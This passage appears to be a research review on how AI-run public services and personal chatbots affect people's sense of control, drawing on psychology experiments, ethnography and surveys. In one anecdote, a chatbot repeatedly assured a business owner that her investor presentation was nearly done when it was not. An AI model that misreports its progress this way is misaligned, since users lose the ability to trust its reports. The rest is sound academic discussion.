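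People seem ready to see AI as competent. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) cite research in which people often trusted algorithms more than trained experts, and associated robots and AI with gods more than with humans. But the paper also cites evidence that people dislike machines making moral decisions. Choosing who gets a kidney or a council flat is a moral decision, so people may admire an AI system's abilities without thinking it acts in their interests.

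The third premise comes from system justification theory. Leaving an AI-run service could be harder than leaving most institutions, because someone who dislikes her bank's AI gains little by switching if every other bank uses one too. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people who have lost their wages to AI live on state payments. However, the evidence on whether dependence creates legitimacy is mixed, and the flood experiment in five European countries counted against the idea.

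The conclusion can hold even if only one of the two accounts is right. On the compensatory account, a lack of control and a trustworthy source of order could be enough for people to support a system. People could also defend a disorderly system because they need it, according to the dependence account.

Its weak point is timing, because humans run the existing arrangement when AI first arrives. The same motive that would later lead people to defend an AI-run court should at first lead them to defend the human judges. People would then endorse AI only if it survived its introduction. Laurin's studies of new laws and a new president suggest that they might. Even then, people might be resigned to the system without approving of it.

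### Belief in progress as a source of order

People who lack control may be able to find order in science and technology, even though few see a computer program as a protector in the way that believers see God. *Start making sense* (Rutjens, 2012) describes four studies of this idea, published earlier as *Yes we can* (Rutjens, van Harreveld and van der Pligt, 2010).

In the first study, 36 participants recalled an unpleasant event, either one they had controlled or one they had not. They then read an essay claiming that human progress is an illusion. The low-control group rated the essay's author 4.42 out of 9, and the high-control group 5.63. In the second study, 155 people argued either that the future was controllable or that it was not. Those who argued that it was not again rated the essay's author lower (4.06 against 5.01), but they rated someone who criticised the Dutch railways about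 the same as the other group did (4.61 against 4.71), so a lack of control had not simply made people harsher.

The fourth study, with 94 participants, is the most relevant to AI because it measured support for particular technologies. The low-control group gave higher priority than the high-control group to funding stem cell research and nanotechnology. They also ranked hybrid and electric cars higher, relative to road pricing and limits on driving, as a way to cut emissions. In a follow-up task, 43 of the participants drew lines showing how they expected the world to change by 2100. The low-control group's lines rose by an average of 17.8 millimetres for technology and 6.8 for morality, compared with 14.1 and 1.1 for the high-control group.

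The task in this study lowered people's sense of directing their own lives (4.39 against 5.26 out of 7), which the task in the God experiment did not do in later samples. But none of the experiments had a neutral group. The effects in the first two experiments were close to one standard deviation, more than twice the average effect that remained after van Elk and Lodder corrected for publication bias.

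The third study compared 25 students on a flight with 18 on a university campus. The passengers felt less in control (3.96 against 5.28 out of 7) and believed more in progress (4.13 against 3.41), but they were no more religious. All 43 students described themselves as non-religious, so the results fit the idea that belief in progress can replace belief in God for people who have no faith. However, the researchers did not randomly assign students to fly, and people on their way to another country may be more hopeful for other reasons.

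Believing in progress also differs from accepting an AI-run system. Rutjens argues that progress comforts people because it promises that *humanity* will one day control its problems. An AI system that takes decisions away from humans could threaten that promise. A person who lacks control might therefore want more money for AI research into cancer and still object to an AI judge. In *Step by step*, Rutjens and his colleagues argue that perceiving order can comfort people even without an outside agent. If so, a predictable AI-run system could appeal to people without seeming like a protector.

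Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Fetchenhauer (2016), in *Belief in scientific-technological progress and life satisfaction*, studied the same belief with surveys. They used data from nearly 1,500 Dutch people and from 72 countries, according to *Science is a good substitute for God* (2016), a Hot Air blog post about the research. People who believed strongly in scientific and technological progress felt more in control of their lives and more satisfied with them. The University of Cologne (2016), where the researchers worked, gives the example of sick people who would once have prayed and now trust modern medicine.

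Belief in progress was correlated with more personal control in these surveys but with less in the flight study (*r* = −.36). Compensatory control theorists can explain both results by saying that a lack of control draws people to the belief, which then restores their sense of control. But if the theory can explain a correlation in either direction, neither correlation is much evidence for it. The survey result may also have a simpler explanation, since people with good jobs and good doctors have reason both to feel in control and to think well of technology.

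Faith in science may also make people less likely to act on problems themselves. *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014) reports four experiments in which portraying science as advancing rapidly made people less inclined to act in environmentally friendly ways. If faith in AI has the same effect, people who expect it to solve society's problems might take less part in politics without deciding that AI should govern them.

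### Automation and religion

If AI can supply order, people who live and work with it should need God less. In data on more than three million people, Jackson and colleagues found that religion declined faster where automation was more common. Across 68 countries between 2006 and 2019, the share of people who called religion important in their daily lives fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many industrial robots and hardly changed in countries with few. The pattern was similar across 110 American metropolitan areas.

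The researchers then looked at individuals. In a New Zealand survey that ran for 11 years, people whose jobs were one standard deviation above average in exposure to AI had 45% lower odds of believing in God. The researchers measured exposure by how important programming was to a job, although many programmers in those years did not work on AI. For changes within the same person, the odds ratio was 0.98, very close to 1, which would mean no relationship. Among 238 employees of an Indonesian food manufacturer, those who used AI more at work were less religious a week later (*r* = −.24), and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for earlier religiosity.

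In an experiment, 1,371 people read about either recent advances in AI or other scientific findings. Those who read about AI reported religious conviction 0.71 points lower on a seven-point scale. But participants were rating whether the reading had strengthened their conviction or made them feel closer to God, and one of the other scientific texts explained photosynthesis, which a believer might see as God's work. The experiment had no neutral group, so it cannot show that AI weakened anyone's faith.

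Jackson and colleagues attribute the decline to technology taking over some of religion's practical uses. People who once prayed for rain or a cure can now turn to a forecast or a scan. The researchers' main studies did not measure personal control, so they cannot show whether AI replaced God as a source of order or just solved problems people used to pray about. Automation can also put people out of work. If automation made people feel less in control and they did not find order in the technology, compensatory control theory would predict more religion in automated regions.

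### The argument for resistance

The case for resistance also depends on people holding AI responsible for what they have lost, seeing it as outside their own group, and thinking they can still reverse the change.

Someone who thinks AI took her job is unlikely to see it as a power acting on her behalf. Jedlička points out that whom the public blames for a layoff matters more than whether AI caused it. If people blame the employer who bought the system, they would have reason to fight the employer and might even welcome AI elsewhere, such as in a housing office whose staff had treated them unfairly.

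A citizen can think of a parliament as "ours" because people like her elect it and sit in it. An AI system has no such tie to her, although a government could try to create one by presenting the system as a national achievement. Workers could also use AI for their own purposes, such as a union checking its members' pay for errors. In such cases, group-based control theorists would expect people to resist AI that serves their opponents and accept AI that strengthens their own group.

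The condition about reversal comes from the 2012 experiments on reactance by Laurin and colleagues. If their results apply to AI, we would expect some people to resent an AI-run system for as long as voters or courts could still remove it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the loss of human influence could eventually become irreversible. If they are right, resentment might fade just as people lose their remaining influence.

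Jedlička argues that new technology provokes revolt. He cites the Luddites, who broke power looms in England in 1811 and 1812, and the rioters who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, though he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also mentions recent hunger strikes against AI and the campaign by American screenwriters for rules on its use. He expects more resistance because AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. These examples show that people sometimes resist, but he chose them for that reason, so they are little help in judging how often a technology spreads without resistance.

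Jedlička also argues that people may act before they have lost anything, because they expect AI to become much more powerful. Most control threat experiments study a personal loss that people remember or imagine, so they do not show how people respond to a loss they expect society as a whole to suffer.

### Good service and unnoticed losses

People's support for an AI-run service may depend mostly on whether it is quick, accurate and fair, and have little to do with control. The flood experiment fits this view, since help affected the government's legitimacy more than dependence did. If support depends only on performance, a run of bad decisions should reduce it equally among people who feel in control and people who don't, and among those who need the service and those who could manage without it.

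People may also lose control without noticing. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that AI could increasingly determine what people do while they still believe they are deciding for themselves. An assistant that recommends some options might gradually lead people to stop considering others, and someone who always accepts its first suggestion would still feel that she had chosen. The paper's computer simulations show that this process is possible, but not that it happens to people.

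Technology can also make people feel more capable. The University of Greifswald's *More People Today Have a Stronger Belief in Their Own Ability* describes a study in which people born more recently believed more strongly that they could shape their lives. The university attributes this partly to technological progress, along with education, resources and individual freedom. The finding makes it plausible that people's sense of control could keep rising as life becomes more convenient, even while their political influence fell. However, the people born more recently may in fact have more control than earlier generations did.

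If people's sense of control does not fall, they have no loss to compensate for and no reason to turn to a group to regain control. They would not feel reactance either, because people feel it only when they notice that they are losing a freedom. They could still come to defend the system if they knew that they depended on it. Otherwise, their opinion of it would probably reflect the quality of the service.

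### An invented case: the benefits office

In a hypothetical case, a city office that helps poor households with their rent replaces its caseworkers with an AI system that decides claims and appeals and sets payments. One claimant, a cleaner with two children, used to phone a caseworker who knew her and sometimes made an exception. She now gets a decision within minutes, and the same facts always produce the same decision, but nobody can make an exception for her.

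In the first month, the council calls the change a trial and could still rehire the caseworkers. Five years later, the caseworkers have other jobs, nearby cities use the same system, and nobody expects the old office to return. The table shows what each view would predict for the cleaner. These predictions are inferences, since the theories do not cover such a case.

| View | First month | After five years |
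|---|---|---|
| Compensatory control theory | Little support, because she cannot yet predict the system's decisions. She may look for order elsewhere, such as in religion. | Support if the system has proved predictable and seems to be on her side |
| System justification theory | Some loyalty to the old office, weakened if she already thinks the change is permanent | Support, especially if she relies on the payments, even if the system is sometimes unfair |
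| Group-based control theory | Joining other claimants to demand the caseworkers back, if they seem able to win | Pressure for changes such as human appeals if the group can still act, and otherwise a turn to outside order |
| Reactance | Anger, and a stronger wish to speak to a person | Little anger unless the council reopens the question |
| Support follows performance | Approval if the rent money arrives on time and in full | The same, with approval falling soon after errors |
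| Unnoticed loss | No reaction, if the system offers her choices that make her feel in charge | No reaction until she needs an exception and finds that none of her choices can get her one |

The caseworkers have stronger reasons to resist than the cleaner. They can blame the system for their lost jobs, they already belong to a group that can act, and they don't need the system's payments. But after five years they have scattered. The office has also lost employees who might have refused to carry out a cruel rule. Kulveit and colleagues think this is one of the ways people lose influence.

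Several of the views predict little protest at the office after five years, so a lack of protest would not show which was right. Researchers could learn more from a month in which the system made many mistakes. If support follows performance, claimants and other residents who knew about the mistakes should become equally critical. If dependence creates legitimacy, the claimants who most needed the money should make the most excuses for the system.

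The council could also hold a secret ballot on bringing the caseworkers back. Claimants who had come to approve of the system would vote to keep it, while those who had only resigned themselves to it would vote for the caseworkers. To separate approval from satisfaction with the service, the council would have to promise that payments would be equally fast and accurate either way.

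## Whether AI lowers or raises people's sense of control

The arguments for endorsement and for resistance share the premise that AI makes people feel less in control. Recent studies suggest that people feel less in control when a government uses AI to make decisions about them, but more in control when they use a chatbot for their own purposes.

### When a government uses AI

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested the assumption directly. They recruited 1,201 people in the UK through Prolific, an online panel, to match the population's mix of sex, age and political affiliation. They registered their predictions in advance and analysed 1,198 people's answers after excluding those who failed both attention checks.

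Each participant read three scenarios about how their country might handle tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. For each scenario, the researchers randomly assigned them one of five versions. In the human version of the welfare scenario, officials check every document by hand, take four to six weeks and sometimes make mistakes. In the benefits version, an AI system checks each claim within minutes, applies the same criteria to everyone and often approves simple claims within a day. The other three versions repeated these benefits and added a problem:

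- Dependency: the office has laid off so many officials that the remaining staff can barely check the system's decisions, and a return to human assessment would be nearly impossible.
- Contestability: supervisors approve most of the system's decisions without a real review. AI also handles the first appeal, and claimants reach a human only through a second, complicated complaint.
- Assessability: nobody knows what criteria the system uses, because its developer refuses to disclose them. Rejected claimants receive a standard letter with generic reasons.

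After each scenario, participants rated their loss of control and their trust in the government from 1 to 7. These are the averages across all three scenarios:

| Version | Loss of control | Trust in government |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 | 3.21 |
| AI with benefits only | 4.50 | 3.71 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 5.43 | about 2.7 |
| AI with benefits and poor contestability | 5.36 | about 2.8 |
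| AI with benefits and poor assessability | 5.43 | about 2.7 |

Every AI version differed significantly from the human one on both measures. The versions that named a problem raised the sense of lost control by 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect. In the version with human officials, 45.4% of people scored above the midpoint of the loss-of-control scale, compared with 81.6% in the dependency version.

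Most of this increase may have little to do with AI, because human officials who had lost their expertise, ignored appeals or refused to give reasons might make people feel just as powerless. No version described such officials. The smaller increase, from 4.14 to 4.50 (about a quarter of a standard deviation), is better evidence about AI itself, because the benefits version mentioned no problems. If anything, the texts were tilted towards AI, since they emphasised the human officials' delays and errors. The smaller increase was significant for tax and bail, but not quite for welfare (0.23 points, *p* = .056).

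The researchers also measured something slightly different from personal control. One of their two statements was "we are losing control over the important decisions of government", which a person can agree with while feeling fully in charge of her own life. The other was that "anonymous forces beyond my control" make decisions that affect the participant's life. This is closer to personal control, but it is also a complaint about who holds power. The experiment shows that people expect to lose influence over the state when it uses AI, but gives weaker evidence that they would feel less able to run their own lives.

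### Why trust rose while control fell

Wuttke and colleagues had predicted that the benefits version would raise trust, but made no prediction about its effect on control. The two results are compatible because a citizen can think that an office works better and that she has less control over it. One of the trust statements was that the government makes "quick and good decisions", the benefit described in the AI scenario. The loss-of-control statements were about who decides, which faster decisions don't change.

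The researchers explain the pattern with principal-agent theory, which is about one party (the principal) handing a task to another (the agent) that it cannot fully supervise. A more capable agent does the job better but is harder to check or overrule. Citizens are the ultimate principals in a democracy, so a government that hands its work to a very capable AI system may serve them better but be less accountable to them.

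A pre-test with 301 other people supports this explanation. Participants rated their agreement that the government "could no longer function effectively without relying on AI systems". Agreement averaged 3.27 after the human version and was 0.81 points higher after the benefits version, which did not mention such reliance. People apparently inferred that an efficient system would be hard to give up. Wuttke and colleagues also suggest that people may find AI impersonal and alien, but they did not test this.

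When the scenario mentioned a problem, trust fell by about a point, to below its level with human officials, even though the text still listed every benefit. The researchers warn of "failure by success", in which a government wins support for AI through quick results, expands its use, and then loses support as the drawbacks become visible. The results make this sequence plausible, but the researchers did not follow anyone through it. Participants read about the drawbacks in a single alarming paragraph, whereas real citizens might discover them slowly or not at all.

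The fall in trust was also less certain for welfare than for tax or bail. In the welfare scenario, trust was reliably lower than with human officials only when nobody could assess the system's criteria. Trust was 0.24 points lower when the scenario mentioned dependency (*p* = .056) and 0.20 lower when it mentioned poor contestability (*p* = .114). The human version described late payments causing claimants hardship, so some participants may have thought a flawed but fast system was no worse.

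In this experiment, "dependency" means that the government relies on AI and cannot easily go back, so it is closer to inescapability than to a citizen's own dependence on the system. Laurin and colleagues had found that Canadian women blamed their country less for a pay gap when they expected leaving Canada to become harder. In contrast, British participants who read that the state could hardly escape its AI system trusted the government less. The British tax and welfare scenarios also mentioned errors that staff could not trace, so the two studies do not clearly contradict each other. But they suggest that irreversibility alone does not make people more supportive of a system when they have just read about it.

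### When people use AI themselves

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about chatbots. Between April and July 2025, they carried out an ethnography, a study that observes and interviews people in their everyday surroundings. It covered 51 people aged 18 to 65: 18 in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin. The main participants all used a chatbot every day, and 40 people in the sample mostly used ChatGPT.

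The main participants first recorded three recent experiences with AI in a video diary. The researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work, and in 12 cases also interviewed them together with a friend or relative. They later spoke to 12 participants again.

The experience that participants reported most often was a stronger sense of agency, meaning the ability to shape their lives according to their own goals. Beacock and colleagues distinguish five areas in which people felt this:

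| Area | What people felt better able to do |
|---|---|
| Instrumental | Complete particular tasks, such as repairing a door |
| Cognitive | Organise their thoughts and form opinions |
| Affective | Understand and manage their emotions |
| Relational | Deal with other people, for example in a job interview |
| Structural | Find their way through institutions and complex systems |

Gains in the structural area were less common than in the others, but they are the most relevant to AI-run systems. A parent in Singapore reported no longer feeling "out of control" after using a chatbot to learn about autism services and judge whether their son's clinicians knew the subject. The chatbot helped this parent deal with the health system but did not change the system itself.

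Errors rarely stop people from using AI. An American business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. Its replies repeatedly confirmed that the work was nearly done, but it failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she thought it had improved her life overall. For a time she had believed that a task was under way when it was not, which shows how far a *feeling* of control can differ from actual control.

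The gains also varied with people's circumstances. People whose daily lives were unpredictable, for instance because they had several jobs and little support, reported the largest gains and used chatbots for more parts of their lives. People with stable lives mostly reported getting tasks done faster, and a young Singaporean who already felt in control of his career, friendships and money noticed no change. Some people who doubted their own judgment felt worse. One American woman kept revising her emails with a chatbot, then blamed herself for wasting time and concluded that the chatbot wrote better than she did.

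The study cannot show that chatbots caused these changes, because it had no comparison group and included only daily users, which left out people who had tried a chatbot and given it up. Google, which sells its own chatbot, funded the research and employed several of the researchers. However, the paper also reports many findings that would be unwelcome to such a company, including participants' fears of becoming dependent on AI or losing the ability to think for themselves.

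A large American survey gives the finding some support. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted in February. Among the 49% who used chatbots, 61% said chatbots helped how productive they were and 9% said they hurt it. Similarly, 58% said chatbots helped how informed they were and 10% said they hurt it. Being productive or informed is not the same as having control, though, and 74% of users said chatbots made no difference to how happy they were. Only about a quarter of all adults used chatbots daily, so the experiences Beacock and colleagues describe may be far from typical.

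### Why the same technology can do both

A person who uses a chatbot decides what to ask, can ignore the answer and can stop at any time. One salesman in the interviews switched to a rival product as soon as his usual one got stuck. A claimant whose welfare office uses AI did not choose the system, cannot overrule it and has no other office to go to. If these differences explain the results, people's sense of control depends on whether they direct the AI or are subject to its decisions.

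The two studies also asked about different kinds of control, Beacock and colleagues about people's own lives and Wuttke and colleagues mostly about the state. Many of the daily chatbot users felt more capable themselves but less able to influence society. They rarely felt that AI gave them more power over the labour market, the government or the technology itself. A German actor and writer described "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society.

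The cleaner in the benefits-office example could experience both effects in a single dispute. The office's AI system might reject her claim, making her feel powerless, and a chatbot might then restore some of her sense of control by helping her write an appeal. Researchers could separate the two effects by varying both whether an official or an AI system judges a claim and whether the claimant has a chatbot to help her.

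A personal app can also act without waiting for instructions, which blurs the line between a tool and a system that decides for people. For *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions*, Oh, Nah and Yang surveyed 297 people about how autonomous the AI applications they used seemed. People who thought their applications were more autonomous also felt a greater threat to their freedom and more reactance. The link between perceived autonomy and threat was stronger among people who felt they had more agency.

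People who felt more reactance had worse attitudes to AI, but people also thought more autonomous applications suited them better, which cancelled out the negative effect. Someone might resent a music app that chooses every song and still like it because it chooses well. The survey measured everything at once, so people who are easily irritated by technology may simply have described it as more autonomous.

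Together, the survey and interviews suggest that AI might raise the sense of control most among people who start with little of it and threaten it among those who start with a lot. This is a guess based on two studies that measured different things. If it is right, it would matter for the theories, because they mostly predict how people react to losing control, and some of the people who have the least control might be gaining it.

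Beacock and colleagues point out that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were not yet widespread at the time of their interviews. As people hand whole tasks to agents, they may feel more capable because more gets done, or less in control because they no longer make the choices along the way. *Perceived loss of autonomy and personal control* develops separate scales for these two losses, using surveys about self-driving cars and automated shopping. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* argues that AI is often too opaque for users to notice what it restricts, so some losses may go unnoticed.

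### How much control people will give up

People may also notice a loss of control and accept it in return for other benefits. Schaap and Bosse (2025) report three preregistered experiments on this trade-off in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, with 211, 210 and 210 people. Participants compared descriptions of an algorithm and a human expert and rated which they would choose, from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The researchers randomly varied whether each one left the final say to the participant and whether it offered high or low benefits. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature affects people's choices.

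In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income, with a predicted return of 3% or 21%. In the second, they had a real pound to invest. In the third, they imagined that a dating service would choose a partner for them with 75% or 95% accuracy. The table shows how much of the variation in choices each feature accounted for (η²):

| Feature | Imagined investment | Real investment | Dating |
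|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's benefits | 25.5% | 24.8% | 10.1% |
| Expert's benefits | 20.1% | 21.4% | 7.5% |
| Final say with the algorithm | 1.4% | 0.5% (not significant) | 14.8% |
| Final say with the expert | 2.0% | 0.0% (not significant) | 13.3% |

Control mattered more than accuracy when people made dating choices, but it hardly mattered when they made investment choices. When only the algorithm left the final say to the participant, the average dating choice was 5.55, clearly favouring the algorithm. When only the expert did, the average was 2.22, favouring the expert. When both offered the same amount of control, people leaned slightly towards the expert (about 3.1). In the investment experiments, they had no reliable preference for either.

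Schaap and Bosse conclude that many people will readily accept technology that takes decisions away from them if it benefits them enough. However, the results depend on how much benefit and control the researchers put at stake. A return of 21% is seven times as large as one of 3%, and control could have mattered more if the gap had been smaller. In the second experiment the difference was 18 pence, so participants had little reason to care who made the final decision.

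A housing office differs from both cases because the claimant does not choose who decides. Someone who gives up the final say in return for a better result may not feel that she has lost any control, because she made that choice herself. The experiments measured what people chose to give up, but not how much control they felt they had afterwards.

### What people say in surveys

In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Kennedy, Yam and colleagues reported that 57% of Americans thought they had "not too much or no control" over the use of AI in their lives. About six in ten wanted more control, 17% were comfortable with the amount they had, and 21% were unsure.

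These answers show that most Americans feel they have little say over AI, but not that AI has lowered their sense of control over their lives. Most people would probably also report little control over how their bank or electricity company works, and few of them feel helpless as a result. To test whether AI lowers people's sense of control, pollsters would need to ask the same people repeatedly how much control they have over their lives, and compare those whose employers or public services adopt AI with those whose do not.

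On government and AI, Pew's February 2026 survey asked about confidence rather than control. Asked how much confidence they had in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively", 41% of people said "not too much" and 26% said "none". The combined 67% was up from 62% in 2024. Asked the same about US companies' ability "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", 59% gave one of those two answers, the same share as in 2024.

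Political loyalty seems to strongly affect the answers about government. Between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans who lacked confidence fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose 20 percentage points to 74%. Government policy on AI also changed over those years, so some people may have been judging the policy. But if AI were simply making citizens feel that they were losing control of the state, confidence should have fallen among supporters of both parties.

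## Whether people who feel less control accept AI more

The endorsement argument works only if people who feel less control are more willing than others to let AI decide. No published experiment appears to have lowered people's general sense of personal control and then measured whether they accept decisions by AI. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on power, surveys of how capable people feel, and polls about politicians and AI. Most of it suggests the opposite, that people who feel powerful or capable accept AI more.

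### Bosses, employees and AI doctors

*Feeling powerful and less emotional* (Ren and Hu, 2026) reports three experiments in China that tried to change how powerful people felt. In the first and third, participants wrote about being either a company owner or an employee. In the second, participants read a description of a hospital visit written in either respectful or neutral language. The respectful version used the polite Chinese word for "you" and phrases such as "provide service for you".

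The first two experiments were about screening for skin cancer. The third was about an AI adviser that would suggest either people to date or a way to invest money.

| Experiment | People | What participants rated | Employee or neutral wording | Boss or respectful wording | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | Preference for a human over an AI doctor (1 to 8) | 5.89 | 4.89 | .001 |
| 2, AI doctor | 600 across both rows | The doctor (1 to 9) | 6.13 | 6.59 | .003 |
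| 2, human doctor | | The doctor (1 to 9) | 7.53 | 7.45 | .64 |
| 3, dating | 365 across both rows | Acceptance of the AI adviser (1 to 9) | 5.11 | 6.01 | .003 |
| 3, investing | | Acceptance of the AI adviser (1 to 9) | 6.02 | 6.06 | .882 |

In the first experiment, people who had imagined being employees preferred the human doctor more strongly than people who had imagined being bosses, by a little over 0.4 standard deviations. If a lack of power drew people to AI, the employees' preference should have been weaker. But neither this experiment nor the third had a neutral group, so the whole difference may have come from imagining being a boss. The task also changed more than how powerful people felt. The manipulation check combined feeling powerful with feeling dominant and confident, and an anxious patient may want a human doctor for reassurance.

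The second experiment did have a neutral group, but the polite wording hardly changed how powerful people felt. The difference was 0.22 points out of 9, or about 0.16 standard deviations (*p* = .052). Ratings of the AI doctor rose more, by 0.28 standard deviations. The change in felt power is probably too small to explain this, so participants may simply have liked the wording.

Ren and Hu think that AI makes most people uneasy, and that people who feel powerful rely less on such feelings. They tested this by comparing dating, which people had rated as emotional, with investing, which people had rated as rational. As they predicted, power affected acceptance of AI only for dating, but they did not measure how much participants relied on their feelings. Assessing a benefits claim is more like planning an investment than choosing a partner, so feeling powerful may make little difference to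 how people see an AI-run benefits office.

Compensatory control theorists could reply that a human doctor is also an outside source of order. People who feel weak may want an expert to take charge, and may trust a human expert more than an AI. To test this, experimenters would need to let participants choose between an AI system, a human expert and deciding for themselves.

People who feel threatened by machines may also look to human institutions for order. PsyPost describes three experiments, the first with 270 Chinese participants, that tested whether the threat of robots lowers people's sense of control and makes them prefer social hierarchy. One of the researchers, Yu, concluded that the threat can push people towards more unequal arrangements, and that the effect weakens when society seems able to manage robots. This fits compensatory control theory, but people turned to a hierarchy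 among humans for order.

### AI assistants that buy without asking

An AI system may itself make people feel powerless. *Autonomy, Power and the Special Case of Scarcity* (Frank and Otterbring, 2023) reports five experiments on AI shopping assistants, with 1,981 people in total. A low-autonomy assistant tells shoppers when the price of a product is best, while a high-autonomy assistant buys it at that moment with the shopper's money, without asking.

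The researchers preregistered the first experiment and used samples of Americans and Britons that were representative in age, gender and ethnicity. The 710 participants imagined buying a digital camera and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to use the assistant. The average was 3.70 for the high-autonomy assistant and 4.85 for the low-autonomy one (*d* = 0.61), and the gap was almost the same in both countries. The gap appeared again in a second experiment with 392 Americans, after adjustment for personality, knowledge of AI and experience with AI assistants.

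The third experiment measured how powerful its 241 participants felt. Those who read about the high-autonomy assistant were less willing to adopt it, by 1.48 points out of 7. They also felt less powerful, which statistically accounted for more than a third of the gap in willingness.

That explanation is weaker than it looks, because Frank and Otterbring randomly assigned the type of assistant but not the sense of power. Participants rated their power after saying whether they would use the assistant, so disliking it may have led them to give lower ratings. The scale also included statements such as "I can get the AI to listen to what I say". Someone whose assistant spends money without asking would naturally disagree, even if they felt powerful in the rest of their life.

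In the last two experiments, the researchers varied whether products were scarce. In one, with 417 Americans, 21.1% chose the high-autonomy assistant when vacuum cleaners were likely to sell out, compared with 15.6% when there were plenty. In the other, with 221 people and set partly on Black Friday, high autonomy reduced people's willingness to adopt the assistant by lowering their sense of power, but only when good cameras were available at all times. The difference between the two settings was only just significant. People seem more willing to let an assistant act alone when acting quickly gets them something they might otherwise miss, although nearly four in five still preferred to be asked when vacuum cleaners were scarce.

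These experiments show how people react when AI takes a decision away from them, not how people who already lack control react to AI. A shopper who dislikes the assistant can also buy the camera herself. Someone who has lost her job and cannot reach a human official might feel differently about an AI system meant to resolve her claim.

Other research on investing gives conflicting hints about such people. Frank and Otterbring's review includes a 2022 study by Flavián and colleagues of 404 people's willingness to use robo-advisers, which are programs that manage investments. People who felt more discomfort with technology, including a lack of control over it, were *more* willing to use one. Similarly, Shepherd and Kay found that Canadians who were confused about the economy trusted the government more to manage it. But in another reviewed study of 2,000 investors, overconfident people were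 the most likely to take up robo-advice.

### How capable people feel

Surveys can measure a sense of control that has built up over years. Mays, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *AI as a boss?*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,254 Americans and found that comfort with AI has two dimensions, comfort with it as a peer and as a superior. Locus of control was strongly associated with both, as were fear of robots, unease about communicating and how competent people felt with technology. It is unclear from the abstract whether people who saw themselves as in charge of their lives were more or less comfortable with AI, so the result does not support either side.

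*Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger study that did report the direction of the link. Magnus Liebherr, Ala Yankouskaya and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 35,018 internet users in 35 countries. Participants rated their autonomy (feeling in control of their decisions), competence (feeling capable and effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). They then rated how willing they would be to let AI teach their child, diagnose an illness, advise them on a minor mental health problem or keep them company day to day.

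| Psychological need | Association with willingness to use AI |
|---|---|
| Competence | Positive, and the most consistent of the three, especially for AI doctors and teachers |
| Autonomy | Positive for AI mental health advisers and companions, and also for expert roles in South Asia and parts of Europe |
| Relatedness | No reliable association worldwide, but a stronger one in some cultures |

Competence is the closest of these to personal control, because people who feel effective believe they can bring about what they want. People who felt less competent were less willing to hand tasks over to AI, the opposite of what we would expect if people turned to AI to compensate for a lack of control. Dolan gives the direction of the associations but no effect sizes, so they may be tiny.

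People who feel capable may accept AI because they expect to notice its mistakes and overrule it. If so, they accept it as a tool they control, and their willingness is weak evidence that they would accept systems nobody can overrule. Each need was also measured with a single short question, and some people rate everything highly, which would create a positive association even if the needs and acceptance of AI were unrelated.

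Willingness varied much more visibly between regions. In sub-Saharan Africa, 62.5% of participants would use an AI companion for help with daily tasks, compared with 32.9% in the Nordic countries. For an AI teacher, the figures were 38.1% in the Arab-Islamic countries and 17.5% in the Nordic ones. People in regions with few doctors or teachers may compare AI with having no doctor or teacher. The researchers could not establish that people in different cultures understood the questions the same way, so they treat these differences as provisional.

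An earlier study found a similar pattern for attitudes to AI in general. *New research reveals how basic psychological needs influence attitudes towards artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2023) describes a survey of 8,806 people in six European countries by Jenna Bergdahl and colleagues. In all six, people who felt competent with technology and connected to others through it were more positive about AI. Autonomy was linked to positive attitudes only in Finland, but people who had all three needs met had fewer negative attitudes.

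Bergdahl and colleagues also questioned Finns twice, about a year apart, in 2021 and 2022. Those whose needs for autonomy and relatedness were met became more positive about AI. This supports the idea that feeling in control comes before accepting AI better than a single survey could. However, the questions were about control over technology, and people who get on well with the technology they already use have an obvious reason to like new technology.

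If AI is already making people feel less in control, and people accept AI to compensate, acceptance should be rising. The evidence conflicts. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 effect sizes from 136 studies covering more than 119,000 people. They found that people were slightly reluctant to accept AI in place of humans, and that this reluctance was shrinking. But *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey, reports that people became less accepting of decisions made by AI. Acceptance could also rise because of growing familiarity or better products, or fall because of bad publicity, without any change in people's sense of control.

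### Thinking about God

Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans are fallible, so they rely less on human advice and become more open to AI. According to Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, they found this effect in eight experiments, on choices of films, financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners. They also found that the use of robo-advisers among 53,563 people in 21 countries was consistent with the experimental results.

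This would matter for the endorsement argument because feeling small is similar to feeling a lack of control. It fits less well with the claim that sources of order can replace one another, because if God already supplies order, someone who has just thought about God should need AI less.

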